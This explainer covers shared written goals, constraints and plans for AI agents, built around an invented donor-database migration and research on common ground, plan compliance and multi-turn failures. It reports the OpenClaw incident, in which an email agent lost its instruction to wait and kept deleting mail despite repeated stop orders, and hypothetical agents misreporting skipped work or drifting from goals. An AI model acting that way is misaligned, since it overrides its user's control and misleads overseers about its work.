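# Explicit, inspectable goals, constraints and plans in work shared by people and AI

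## What does it mean to make goals and constraints explicit in work shared with AI?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or booking a ticket, to finish a task. People who give an agent work have a goal, constraints the agent must not violate, and often an idea of how the work should be done. They leave much of this unsaid or mention it piecemeal in a chat. Making it explicit means putting it in a shared representation, a record that both the people and the AI system can read and use.

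Managers have long written down goals for one another. Doing so is more urgent with agents because they work for long stretches without anyone watching each step. OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### Agents, goals, constraints, plans and checkpoints

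Unlike a chatbot, an agent runs in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the loop into three steps: gather context, take an action, and observe the outcome. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and lets the model continue without a new prompt each time. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds a memory and a check on results to these parts. An expert group of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, uses a similar definition, given in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. The group reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for several agents that coordinate over long periods.

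An invented example can illustrate the other terms. A charity must move 12,000 donor records from an old database to a new one before a mailing, and gives the job to an agent. The charity may not email anyone marked "do not contact". A staff member must approve a trial import of 100 records before the agent moves the rest.

A *goal* is an outcome that people want the work to bring about. Here, it is to have 12,000 correct records in the new system before the mailing date. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that goals nest. Asking why the records are being moved leads up to the mailing and then to whatever the charity raises money for, while asking how leads down to exporting and importing files.

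A *constraint* is a limit the work must respect whatever else it achieves. If the migration results in even one email to a marked donor, it breaks the constraint, however well the rest goes. A *plan* sets out the steps to the goal and who does each one. In this migration, the agent exports the old records, matches the old fields to the new ones and imports 100 records. A member of staff looks at those 100, and then the agent imports the other 11,900.

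The review of the trial import is a *checkpoint*, a set point at which work stops until someone has inspected or approved it. Checkpoints reduce an agent's autonomy, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent with little autonomy as one that pauses often for approval. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, observe that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message records consent too late. If the charity's new system sends a welcome email whenever it gains a contact, any marked donor among the 100 will already have been emailed when someone reviews the trial import, so the charity also needs a checkpoint before that import.

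### Where a goal or a limit can live

Each of these items can sit in somebody's head, in a chat, in a file or in the model's learned behaviour.

If only the fundraising manager knows that the deadline exists because the mailing depends on the move, a human colleague might still work this out from last year's mailing, or ask. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that delegation between people relies on professional training, office knowledge and conversation, and that none of these works reliably with an AI agent. The person who delegates therefore has to write the reasons down beforehand, in a form the agent can follow and the person can later inspect. People's ideas of their goals are also less complete, and less alike, than they suppose. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised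 as important. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific team whose agent asked the group questions one at a time, and three members gave three different answers to the same question.

A limit typed into a chat is explicit, but the agent may lose it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to an email inbox. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. By Yue's account, which the blogger Simon Willison reposted, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more, and the instruction was lost. Over the next few minutes Yue typed increasingly blunt orders to stop, while the agent kept running commands to clear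 out old mail. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also rests on Yue's report. If the charity had given its rule on marked donors only in a chat, its 12,000 records could have triggered compaction and the rule could have been lost in the same way.

Goals and constraints written in a file remain available after the conversation ends. The file may be a plan that the agent drafts for review in a plan mode, a context file that a coding agent reads at the start of each session, or a specification of what the finished work must do. The charity could keep a single page with the goal, the rule on marked donors and the trial import, so that staff and the agent could return to it after a crash or a weekend. The page will be out of date, though, if the mailing date changes and nobody updates it.

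Learned behaviour is the hardest of these places to inspect. Training leaves a model with tendencies that nobody wrote into the task. The charity's agent might helpfully honour opt-outs without being told to. It might also merge records that look like duplicates, and if a married couple share an email address and only one of them has opted out, the merged record could lose the opt-out. Baum and colleagues warn that an agent may have "inherited or developed dispositions that diverge from the agenda" its user has set. Staff will usually notice such a tendency only through its effects.

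### Explicit, inspectable, contestable, revisable

A record can have four distinct properties. It is *explicit* if someone has written it down, *inspectable* if the people it affects can read it, *contestable* if someone can object to it and get an answer, and *revisable* if it can change and the change takes effect. An explicit rule may lack the other three, though people often talk as if writing it down guaranteed them.

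Suppose the manager types the rule on marked donors into a private session with the agent. The rule is now explicit, but the charity's database officer never sees it. The officer knows that staff used to type "no mail please" into a notes field instead of ticking the box. Moving the rule to a shared folder lets the officer read it, but the donors who will get the email still can't. Shi and DiFranzo raise this problem for third parties in general, noting that an operator may hold a complete technical log while the person affected isn't told about the action and has no way to seek a correction.

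Shi and DiFranzo also reviewed 63 public documents on agent systems, 46 of them research papers, to see what each made clear. Of these, 37 clearly described traces of what the agent had done, 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and 1 clearly described a way to challenge an action. They chose the documents for their detail, so the sample is not representative, and developers may have controls that they do not describe. Still, if ways to challenge an action were common, documents chosen for their detail ought to have shown more than one.

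*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanation, which informs people about the logic of an AI system used in public services, from contestation, which lets them challenge its decisions. A donor might read on the charity's website that the mailing goes to "all active supporters", think this is wrong, and find no address to write to.

Scholars disagree about how much contestability should cover. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes a wide definition, under which systems must be "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout their lifecycle. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes a much narrower one, under which people must get information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. It also distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision.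 For example, a donor who vaguely remembers opting out might get the charity to look into it, while a donor with a copy of the letter should get the decision overturned.

A system can also answer an objection politely and change nothing. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) counts the ability to put things right as part of contestation. For agents, revision is worth treating separately because this failure happens so easily. For example, the manager may agree with the donor and correct the shared file, while the agent keeps working from the copy it read that morning. Schmude and colleagues note that much current AI gives people no way to update its decisions in response to a challenge.

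A correction may fix one case but leave the same error in others. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes local contestability, where a user corrects one case, from global contestability, where the correction persists and improves later cases. If the charity takes one donor off one list, the correction is local. If it changes the import to read the notes field as well, the correction covers every donor in the same position.

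These properties can develop in any order. A file that the agent may rewrite is fully revisable, but the agent could change it overnight, before anyone has had a chance to object. Staff might not even notice the change unless the file keeps its *provenance*, the record of who or what wrote each entry, when, and on what basis.

### Common ground and shared mental models

The idea of *common ground*, from the study of language, helps explain why people who have all read the same file may still misunderstand each other. Common ground is what the parties to a conversation know and know that the others know. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example using emails. If Betty writes separately to Fred and Barney that she will be in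 town, both men know it, but it becomes common ground between them only if she writes to them jointly. The charity's file works like the separate emails if the manager and the database officer have each read it but neither knows that the other has.

Team members have a *shared mental model* when they understand the task and one another in compatible ways. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) reports that human teams with similar models perform better because members can predict what their teammates will need and do. The review found no quantitative link between any version of the idea and better performance in teams of people and AI.

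Working with agents adds further obstacles. Herbert Clark, writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, argues that chatbots can establish only limited personal common ground, because it rests on shared experiences and chatbots have no biography. Access to the same documents does not fill this gap by itself. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues followed had a shared repository of notes, data definitions and specifications, but members did not necessarily check it for updates, and the agents did not reliably bring up earlier material when it mattered.

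### Joint performance

The benefit at issue is *joint performance*, the quality of the result that person and AI reach together. For the charity, this means how many of the 12,000 records arrived intact, how many marked donors got an email, and whether the new system was ready for the mailing. Staff may also report that they liked working with the agent, that they trusted it or that it saved them an afternoon, but all of that can be true even if the migration went wrong.

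*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a study of a spreadsheet agent whose work was divided into steps. Participants praised this division and found that it made checking easier, but they struggled to assess whether the agent had chosen well because the explanations often left out why it had picked one option over another.

Trust is useful only when it is *calibrated*, meaning that people trust an output when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. A manager who approves a faulty trial import because the last three were fine trusts the output but gets a bad result. The feeling of being understood needs similar caution. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* distinguishes how similar team members' knowledge is from how similar they believe it to be.

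Speed is also misleading because it can leave a team with work that no one person fully understands. Lindley and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning team of seven, whose members reported that agents increased output and so widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. Molinaro and colleagues complain that attempts to value AI tools focus on output, time saved and the quality of preset tasks, and neglect the outcomes that matter to workers. The charity needs to meet its mailing date, but finishing a week early is worth little unless someone uses the week to check the records.

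### Three links between a record and a better result

A written goal or constraint can improve the result only if the record is correct, the AI acts on it, and people examine and update it. Baum and colleagues make finer distinctions, separating failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection.

A record can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* quotes the psychologist Nancy Cooke's warning that team members could have similar knowledge "and they could all be wrong". If the charity's file defines a marked donor as one with a ticked box, the manager, agent and reviewer can all agree on that definition and still email everyone whose refusal is recorded only in the notes field. An *acceptance criterion*, a stated test that finished work must pass, would miss the mistake if it used the same definition. For example, the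 work would pass a test that checks whether both systems hold the same number of ticked boxes.

An agent may also fail to follow a correct record. Molinaro and colleagues, who favour explicit goals, concede that representing a goal is different from acting on it, and present their proposal as infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution. *Plan compliance* is the degree to which an agent's actions match the plan it was given. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal over a long task. The charity's agent might apply the filter for marked donors to the first few thousand records, hit an import error, and rebuild the list from the raw export without the filter.

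People have to open the file, notice what is wrong and change it. Lindley and colleagues tried this themselves from March to October 2026, in a repository where their agents turned first to written goals and specifications. Those files often went unchanged as the team's thinking developed, much of it in meetings whose 186 transcripts were in the same repository. By the team's own account, the most noticeable gap was the failure to repair outdated goals. These researchers study shared understanding professionally, so a charity in the week before a mailing is unlikely to do better without help.

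## Why write goals and plans down, and what are the arguments against it?

Researchers argued about writing down goals and plans long before language models existed. Those who wanted computers to act as partners tried to state exactly what partners must agree on. Sociologists and anthropologists who watched people at work saw them cooperate with far less agreement. Both sets of arguments apply to AI agents with some changes, because an agent lacks much of what a human colleague brings to a job.

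### What partners have to agree on

Two people can have the same goal without having a joint one. In 1991 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described the difference in a theory of *joint intention*. Suppose the charity's manager and database officer move the donor records themselves. Under this theory, they intend the move jointly only if each wants it and both know they share this aim. They must also stay committed until both believe the move is finished, impossible or no longer worth doing. If only the officer learns that the old database is corrupt, the officer may stop trying to move the records but still has to tell the manager.

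This duty to report matters a great deal for AI agents. According to Geib, George and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Architecture for Common Ground in Collaboration*, models like Cohen and Levesque's call for communication when observations are incomplete, a result is unexpected, or a goal changes. An agent that skips 300 unreadable records and reports the job as done has failed in this duty, even if nobody could have read them.

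Joint intention leaves open how the partners will do the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address this with a theory called SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan cook a dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. To have a shared plan, they must both believe that the same recipe, or set of steps, will produce the dinner, and each must know that the other believes this. Each must intend the dinner to happen and the other to succeed. Every step also needs its own plan, which may belong to one of them or to both. Dan has to know if Kate will want the only pan at six o'clock, but he doesn't have to know how she makes mushroom puffs.

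Grosz and Kraus expected such plans to have gaps. Kate may have decided to make mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, and the pair may start cooking before deciding who whips the cream. They fill in the plan as they go and revise it when they turn out to be wrong. Grosz and Kraus offered their theory as a specification for designers of cooperative machines, not as a full description of how people behave.

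In the 2004 paper "Ten challenges for making automation a team player", the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues argued that people who work together must be able to predict and redirect one another, and must keep repairing their common ground. Aircraft automation was often hard to predict. It could compensate for ice on a wing without alerting the crew, who then had to take over late and unprepared. Lindley and colleagues see this work as a precedent for what they ask of teams that include AI agents. A written plan should make an agent easier to predict, provided the agent follows it, and letting people edit the plan gives them a way to redirect the agent.

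But none of these theorists claimed that partners must write anything down. People can arrive at shared beliefs by talking or by watching each other. In an example from Geib and colleagues, a member of a rescue team asks for someone to move the victim in Room 23, and a teammate silently picks the victim up. Everyone now knows the teammate has accepted the request. Geib and colleagues conclude that common ground is too rich to communicate in full, so partners must infer much of it. A written record doesn't guarantee common ground either. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the whole staff's shared display. The brigade commander still called one officer to make sure the officer had seen it.

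It is also unclear whether an AI agent counts as a partner. Lindley and colleagues avoid the question of what an agent really believes by using "understands" to refer only to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, both of which people can check. Under SharedPlans, an agent could also do part of a job without being a partner, because partners can contract work out. Kate can pay a garage to change her car's oil without planning the rest of the car's service with the mechanic. Much delegation to agents looks more like this than like cooking together. If so, the agent needs a clear account of its own job and its limits, and perhaps not much else.

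### Why an agent may need more in writing than a colleague

People in conversation keep checking that they have understood each other. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a model did so. The researchers took 300 conversations in which a person taught English, gave emotional support or asked for donations, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next turn at each point. The model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, a prompt meant to correct this raised follow-up questions to 42% of turns, above the human rate of 28%. But clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant, stayed near 1%, against 3% for people.

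*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of chats with ChatGPT and Bing Chat, and found that the models asked for clarification a third as often as their users did. But in a third set of conversations, where a human played the assistant, that human asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. The difference in corrections is more telling. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model and 3% of their turns with the human assistant, though the conversations covered different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the chats also used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

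Models can often tell that a question is ambiguous and answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. When given the questions to answer, they nearly always did so without seeking clarification. Even the models most inclined to seek it did so only about 5% of the time.

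This seems to favour writing more down, since the agent won't ask. But Su and Cardie also found that models asked even less when they had background documents to read. If a long specification has the same effect, it may fill some gaps but make the agent less likely to ask about the rest. The study used short questions and models that companies have since replaced. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that some tools, including Microsoft's Copilot Researcher, now start by asking questions. It also cites evidence that people are less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believe their partner is an AI, so the problem isn't only with the agent.

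Models also lose track of requirements that arrive one at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes as they melt, and wants 60. The same model received the whole problem at once in some runs and one message at a time in others, starting with only the question of how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions were spread over several messages. Models kept 95% of their performance when the same pieces arrived in a single bulleted message, so the rewording didn't explain the drop. In the longer conversations, models guessed at missing facts, answered too early and then kept relying on their first answer.

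That is good evidence for collecting requirements in one place, but weaker evidence for keeping a running record beside the conversation. Laban and colleagues tested both with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 93% when it received the full instruction at once and 59% when it received it in pieces. The score rose to 77% if the user restated everything at the end, but only to 65% if the user restated everything so far in each message, which is closer to an agent rereading a file as it works. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. A record may therefore help most when people use it to start a new conversation after the old one has become muddled.

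In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability. If they are right, clearer statements of intent should help even if models stay as they are.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who add facts, change facts and switch to a related task. After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99% to 80.5%. Most of the drop came from the switches. Accuracy was 96% after two late facts on their own and 97% after two changed facts, but 87.5% after two switches of task. On database queries that followed a switch, restating everything the user currently wanted at every turn raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, still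 below the 80% the model reached when it got the request in one message. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested five models and found that all of them still did worse when requirements came piecemeal, though how much worse varied with the model and the task.

Tack and colleagues held back fewer facts than Laban and colleagues did in the snowball problem, so their results are not strictly comparable. Even so, strong models now seem to need more help noticing that the goal has changed than collecting scattered facts. Unfortunately, a written record goes out of date when the goal changes.

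People also write down for AI what they expect a colleague to know without being told. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to describe a project of several months twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI system, with 20 minutes for each version. The versions for AI averaged 346 words and those for people 175. The versions for people gave aims, reasons and open questions, while those for AI gave templates, lists of approved sources and instructions to stop and report. One engineer feared that an AI told only to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, where a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. A designer planning a home renovation listed the city offices that the AI should consult, but thought that a person who needed to be told to go to the planning department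 wasn't worth hiring.

Nobody ran these specifications, so the study shows what experienced users think agents need, which may be more than agents actually need. All 16 participants worked at the researchers' own institution. They also did not like this way of working, and wanted an AI that would question the brief before starting. One participant, intimidated by the "finality" of a list of instructions, went back and added points where the AI had to get approval.

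In the Microsoft paper *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration*, Tankelevitch and Rintel (2026) argue that as AI produces more of the material, people spend more of their effort on planning, coordinating and judging, all of which depend on goals. A goal is a "first-class abstraction" when software stores and handles it as a separate item, as a calendar does a meeting, rather than as text in a document. Tankelevitch and Rintel reviewed commercial tools and found that these help people track goals but not formulate them, agree on them or use them as context for other work.

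Molinaro and colleagues develop the same idea, with goals linked to one another in a graph. In their example, the right summary of a report depends on whether the user has a meeting in an hour or has just joined the project, and an AI that knows the goal can tell which summary to write. They also cite experiments in which people who monitored their progress were more likely to reach their goals. But those experiments studied people pursuing their own goals, and they don't show that an agent will do better work because a person has written a goal down. Molinaro and colleagues propose the goal graph without testing it, and they accept that research and other exploratory work may need goals that stay provisional.

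### What a plan leaves out

The best-known criticism of plans came from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the photocopier company Xerox. In a 1987 book, Suchman described people struggling with a copier whose help system was built on the assumption that each user was following a plan. It went wrong whenever they did something else. Suchman used the example of canoeing through rapids. A canoeist may well plan a route beforehand, but has to respond to the current once in the water. The plan is still useful because it puts the canoeist in a good position to start. Suchman argued that plans are resources people draw on when they act, but do not determine what they do.

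Grosz and Kraus could accept most of this, since the partners they describe also begin with partial plans and revise them. The remaining disagreement is about where competence comes from. Suchman's canoeist can safely drop the plan because of years of practice. People who write long instructions for AI do so because they doubt that it has comparable skill to rely on. A participant in Petridis and colleagues' study expected an AI system to "steamroll right ahead" unless told when to stop. This reply to Suchman will get weaker as agents get better at improvising.

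Suchman's point also applies more to steps than to limits. If the charity's new database rejects foreign postcodes, the agent should depart from its plan, but it should still not email anyone marked "do not contact". Even a limit needs interpretation, though. If a donor with that mark writes in to ask for a receipt, the rule forbids the agent from emailing one, which everyone at the charity would think absurd.

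Somebody has to deal with such cases, and with the many small adjustments a plan leaves to the people involved. In 1992 Kjeld Schmidt and Liam Bannon wrote about this as *articulation work*, the work of fitting different people's tasks together. When the trial import slips to Thursday, someone has to tell the database officer, find out whether the officer is free to check it, and warn the mailing house. Lindley and colleagues stress that formal records of roles and plans do not remove this work. A page with the date on it may still save three phone calls, so records are worth keeping, but there is reason to distrust any estimate of time saved that leaves out the calls people still make.

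Another objection is that people can work together without agreeing on what they are doing. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer showed this in 1989 with the early history of a zoology museum at Berkeley. Trappers, amateur naturalists, university administrators and scientists all contributed to its collection, for different reasons. A trapper, for example, could record where an animal was caught without having a view on evolution. The groups cooperated through what Star and Griesemer called *boundary objects*, such as specimens, maps and standard forms. These were loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough to pass from one group to another.

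A goal file might work in the same way. The charity's manager may take "clean records" to mean that no letters bounce, while the database officer takes it to mean that no donor appears twice. Each can apply their own reading to their own part of the work, and making them settle on a definition might start an unnecessary argument. But if they hand the whole job to an agent, it has to apply one reading to all of it, perhaps without anyone noticing that it made a choice. Vague goals are therefore riskier in delegated work than they were in the museum, at least where the different readings lead to different actions.

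### Who writes the record and who gains from it

In 1988 Jonathan Grudin, a researcher on human-computer interaction, asked why so much software for groups had failed. One reason was that the people who had to do extra work weren't the ones who benefited. Software that schedules meetings automatically, for example, helps the manager who calls the meeting, but it works only if everyone else keeps an electronic calendar up to date, including people who have no use for one. Many of them didn't, so the software didn't help the manager either.

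This argument is weak when someone writes a specification for their own agent and gets the result the same afternoon, but it is much stronger in a team. If the charity's database officer writes a page on the history of the notes field, the person who benefits most may be a colleague whose agent reads it next spring. Writing goals down can even harm the writer. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that a lasting record of people's goals would make their work more visible to managers and could lead to excessive monitoring. People who expect this have a good reason to write safe, uninformative goals.

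An AI agent can draft the record from messages, documents and meetings. That removes most of the work of writing, but someone still has to check the draft. Checking is hard because, as Molinaro and colleagues explain, the evidence available to an AI system mostly concerns what people have already done, while a goal concerns what they want next. They also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which AI systems shaped a project's requirements in ways that users did not always recognise. A person could therefore approve a draft in good faith without noticing that it includes a goal nobody chose.

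People may also care less about goals they didn't write. In an experiment by Chi and colleagues, which Molinaro and colleagues describe, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-written ones, even when the AI-written goals were equally relevant and better formulated. This matters less if an agent will do the work, but it still matters for the person who is supposed to notice when the work has gone wrong. Having AI draft the goals and plans therefore answers Grudin's objection only where the person who has to read the draft also gains from reading it. Otherwise, the team may replace an empty record with one that nobody has checked.

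### The objectives that people forget

Research from 2008 complicates the arguments both for and against writing goals and plans down. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to list their objectives for a decision that mattered to them, and later to pick out the relevant ones from a longer list. In three studies, people had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. Molinaro and colleagues note that the same thing happened in strategic decisions within an organisation.

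The lists of goals that Bond's participants wrote down left out about half of what they cared about. An agent that took such a list literally would ignore the missing goals, and its user might be more confident in the result because the list looked complete. A colleague with only a vague brief might have guessed some of them. The study therefore supports Suchman's suspicion of statements that people make before they start, though advocates of written goals can also reasonably take it as proof that memory is a poor place to keep goals.

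It doesn't support leaving goals unwritten, though, because people recognised the missing objectives when shown them, even though they hadn't listed them when asked. An AI system could easily suggest candidate objectives, as Molinaro and colleagues propose. But people may have ticked whatever looked sensible, so some of the "forgotten" objectives in Bond's studies may never have been theirs. An AI that suggests plausible goals would run the same risk every time.

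### What each side should expect from an experiment

Comparing people who share a written record with an AI to people who only chat with it wouldn't settle much. Writing down a goal takes thought, so the writers might do better even if the AI never saw what they wrote. Laban and colleagues' bulleted message also shows that a model can benefit from getting everything at once, without a lasting record. A fair test would also need one group that writes down its goals but keeps them from the AI, and another that puts the same content into a single opening message.

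With those controls in place, anyone who follows Grosz and Kraus should still expect the shared record to give better results, and its advantage to grow as the work gets longer and involves more people. They should also expect teams to do better when their members describe the plan in the same way. Star and Griesemer's work suggests instead that teams could disagree about the purpose of the work and do just as well, so long as they agreed about what they pass to one another.

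If Suchman is right, a detailed plan should do little harm on routine work, but if something unexpectedly breaks halfway through, an agent that keeps to the written steps should do worse than one that has only the goal and the limits. Grosz and Kraus would expect that difference to disappear if people and the agent can revise the plan together. Schmidt and Bannon's argument implies that this revision will take about as much talking as before, and that teams that stop talking because they have a document will do worse.

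Grudin's argument is hard to test in a laboratory, because researchers pay participants to write the record. A better test would observe ordinary work over several months. If Grudin is right, people would write fewer entries over time where they gain nothing from them. If AI drafted the entries, there would still be many, but people would leave some of the errors in them uncorrected.

Bond's findings suggest a simpler experiment. Half the participants would list their objectives and give the list to an agent. The other half would write a list, revise it after seeing suggested additions, and then give it to the agent. If forgotten objectives matter, the second group should find the finished work closer to what they wanted. If the two groups are equally satisfied, either the agent was already guessing the missing objectives, or people cared about them less than they said.

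## What forms can a shared goal, constraint or plan take?

The charity could record its rule about "do not contact" donors as a sentence, a step in a list, an entry in a network of goals, a test or a logical formula. These forms run from loosest to most precise. Software can check more of a precise rule, but fewer people can read it. Even the most precise version doesn't cover every case, and each version misses a different one.

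### Free prose

The simplest form is a sentence, such as "Do not email anyone marked 'do not contact'." Anyone at the charity can read it, and so can an agent. Prose can also express tone, doubts and reasons, which the more precise forms handle badly. But software has no fixed procedure for checking whether the agent obeyed the sentence. A second language model could read the agent's log and judge, but its judgement would depend on how it interpreted the sentence.

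Small choices of wording can change what an agent does. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, interviewed developers who write a specification, a plan and a task list before an agent writes any code. One developer's team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional. The paper also gives the example of a request for a "fast" database query, where an agent may choose a speed itself instead of asking. The charity's sentence has a similar gap. If the agent sends every address to the mailing house and the mailing house emails them all, the agent itself has still emailed nobody.

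Adding a reason might close this gap. "Do not email anyone marked 'do not contact', because they have asked us to leave them alone" gives the agent grounds to keep marked donors off the mailing house's list too. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, explains its rules so that Claude can usually understand a situation well enough to work out the same rules itself. When Anthropic announced it, the company wrote that its earlier list of standalone principles lacked explanations, and that models need reasons to cope with new situations. Anthropic kept firm rules for a few high-stakes cases, such as helping with a biological attack, and acknowledged that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable".

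The evidence on whether giving reasons for rules helps is mixed, and it comes from training models, not from instructing them for a task. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small model on the same rules with and without reasons, then rewarded it for breaking them, and found that the reasons made little difference. Better reasons might have worked, because the main one they used was that the rules served American interests, an odd reason to refuse to help someone cause harm. They also cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that explaining values can help good behaviour carry over to new situations. In work by Li and colleagues, which they cite too, such explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules as an excuse for breaking them.

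An agent can also use the reason for a constraint to justify an exception. If a marked donor gave £500 last week, the agent might decide that this person obviously doesn't want to be left alone, and send the email.

### A list of steps

As part of a plan, the rule becomes something to do at a particular point:

1. Export the records from the old database.
2. Take everyone marked "do not contact" off the mailing list.
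3. Import 100 records and wait for a member of staff to approve them.
4. Import the remaining records.
5. Send the mailing.

This list is as easy to read as the sentence and easier to change, since anyone can move or delete a line. Software can check that the agent reported the steps in order and didn't start step 4 without approval. It can't check from the list whether the agent did a step well, for instance whether the agent removed every marked donor at step 2.

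Lists are also a poor way to express limits that apply all the time. Here the agent applies the rule about marked donors only once, in step 2. If a donor opts out on Tuesday, after that step, and the mailing goes out on Thursday, the agent can complete every step correctly and still email that donor. The charity could repeat step 2 just before the mailing, but the list doesn't show why the step is there twice, so someone tidying it up could easily delete the second one.

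### A goal graph

Molinaro and colleagues propose keeping the purpose of each piece of work attached to it. Each goal is a separate entry in a graph, a network of linked entries. Each entry answers seven questions, which the charity might answer for its migration as follows.

| Question | What the answer records | The charity's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The outcome, and what success would look like | 12,000 correct records in the new database |
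| Who? | The people responsible | The database officer |
| Who else? | Collaborators, other people with a stake, and the intended audience | The fundraising manager, the mailing house and the donors |
| When? | Deadlines, duration and repetition | Before the mailing date |
| Where? | The software, files and places involved | Both databases and the mailing list |
| Why? | The broader goals it serves | Send the mailing |
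| How? | The smaller goals that lead to it | Export, trial import, full import |

The answers to "why" and "how" are links to other entries, so software can trace them from the full import up to the mailing, or back down. A goal can serve more than one broader goal. For example, removing duplicate records helps both the mailing and the charity's annual accounts. There can also be several ways to reach a goal.

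In the graph, Molinaro and colleagues also draw solid outlines around goals that a person has set or endorsed, and dotted outlines around goals that an AI system has only inferred. Suppose the agent notices the manager asking about printing prices and infers the goal "make the mailing cheaper". The goal's outline would stay dotted until the manager accepted it. Without that distinction, the agent might leave out overseas donors who are expensive to mail to, in pursuit of a goal that nobody had chosen.

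Each entry also has a status, which shows whether people are still pursuing the goal, have completed it or have abandoned it. A change history records revisions to the goal and its links. If the mailing moves a week earlier, the history would show the old and new dates, so people could see why the trial import became urgent. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that the agent retrieve only the goals relevant to each request, not the whole graph, and show the user which ones it relied on whenever they significantly change its response.

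People can read such entries without training, though a graph of several hundred might be too hard to follow. Software could find unanswered questions, or an import due after the mailing that depends on it, but it couldn't determine whether a goal was worth pursuing.

None of the seven questions covers what must not happen. The charity could instead write its rule as a goal, "no marked donor hears from us", with a "why" link to "keep donors' trust" and "how" links to filtering the list and switching off the new system's welcome email. The person tidying up the plan would then see what the filter was for. But the mailing also has the goal of raising as much money as possible, and some marked donors used to give generously. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that a more advanced graph could flag conflicting goals. Even then, someone would have to decide that the rule about marked donors always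 takes priority, and the seven questions have no place to record that decision.

The goal graph is still an untested proposal, so it's unclear whether people would answer seven questions for each goal, or whether an agent would do better with the answers than with a paragraph containing the same facts.

### Acceptance criteria and tests

The charity could also turn its rule into an acceptance criterion for the finished work: "No donor marked 'do not contact' in the old database has an email waiting to go out." Anyone can read that. A programmer, or the agent itself, can then turn it into a test that a computer runs:

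```python
def test_no_marked_donor_in_queue():
    marked = {d.id for d in old_database if d.do_not_contact}
    queued = {email.donor_id for email in outgoing_emails}
    assert not (marked & queued)
```

The first line names the test. The second collects the ID numbers of all marked donors, and the third collects those of all donors with an email waiting. In the last line, `&` picks out the numbers that appear in both collections, and `assert not` makes the test fail if there are any.

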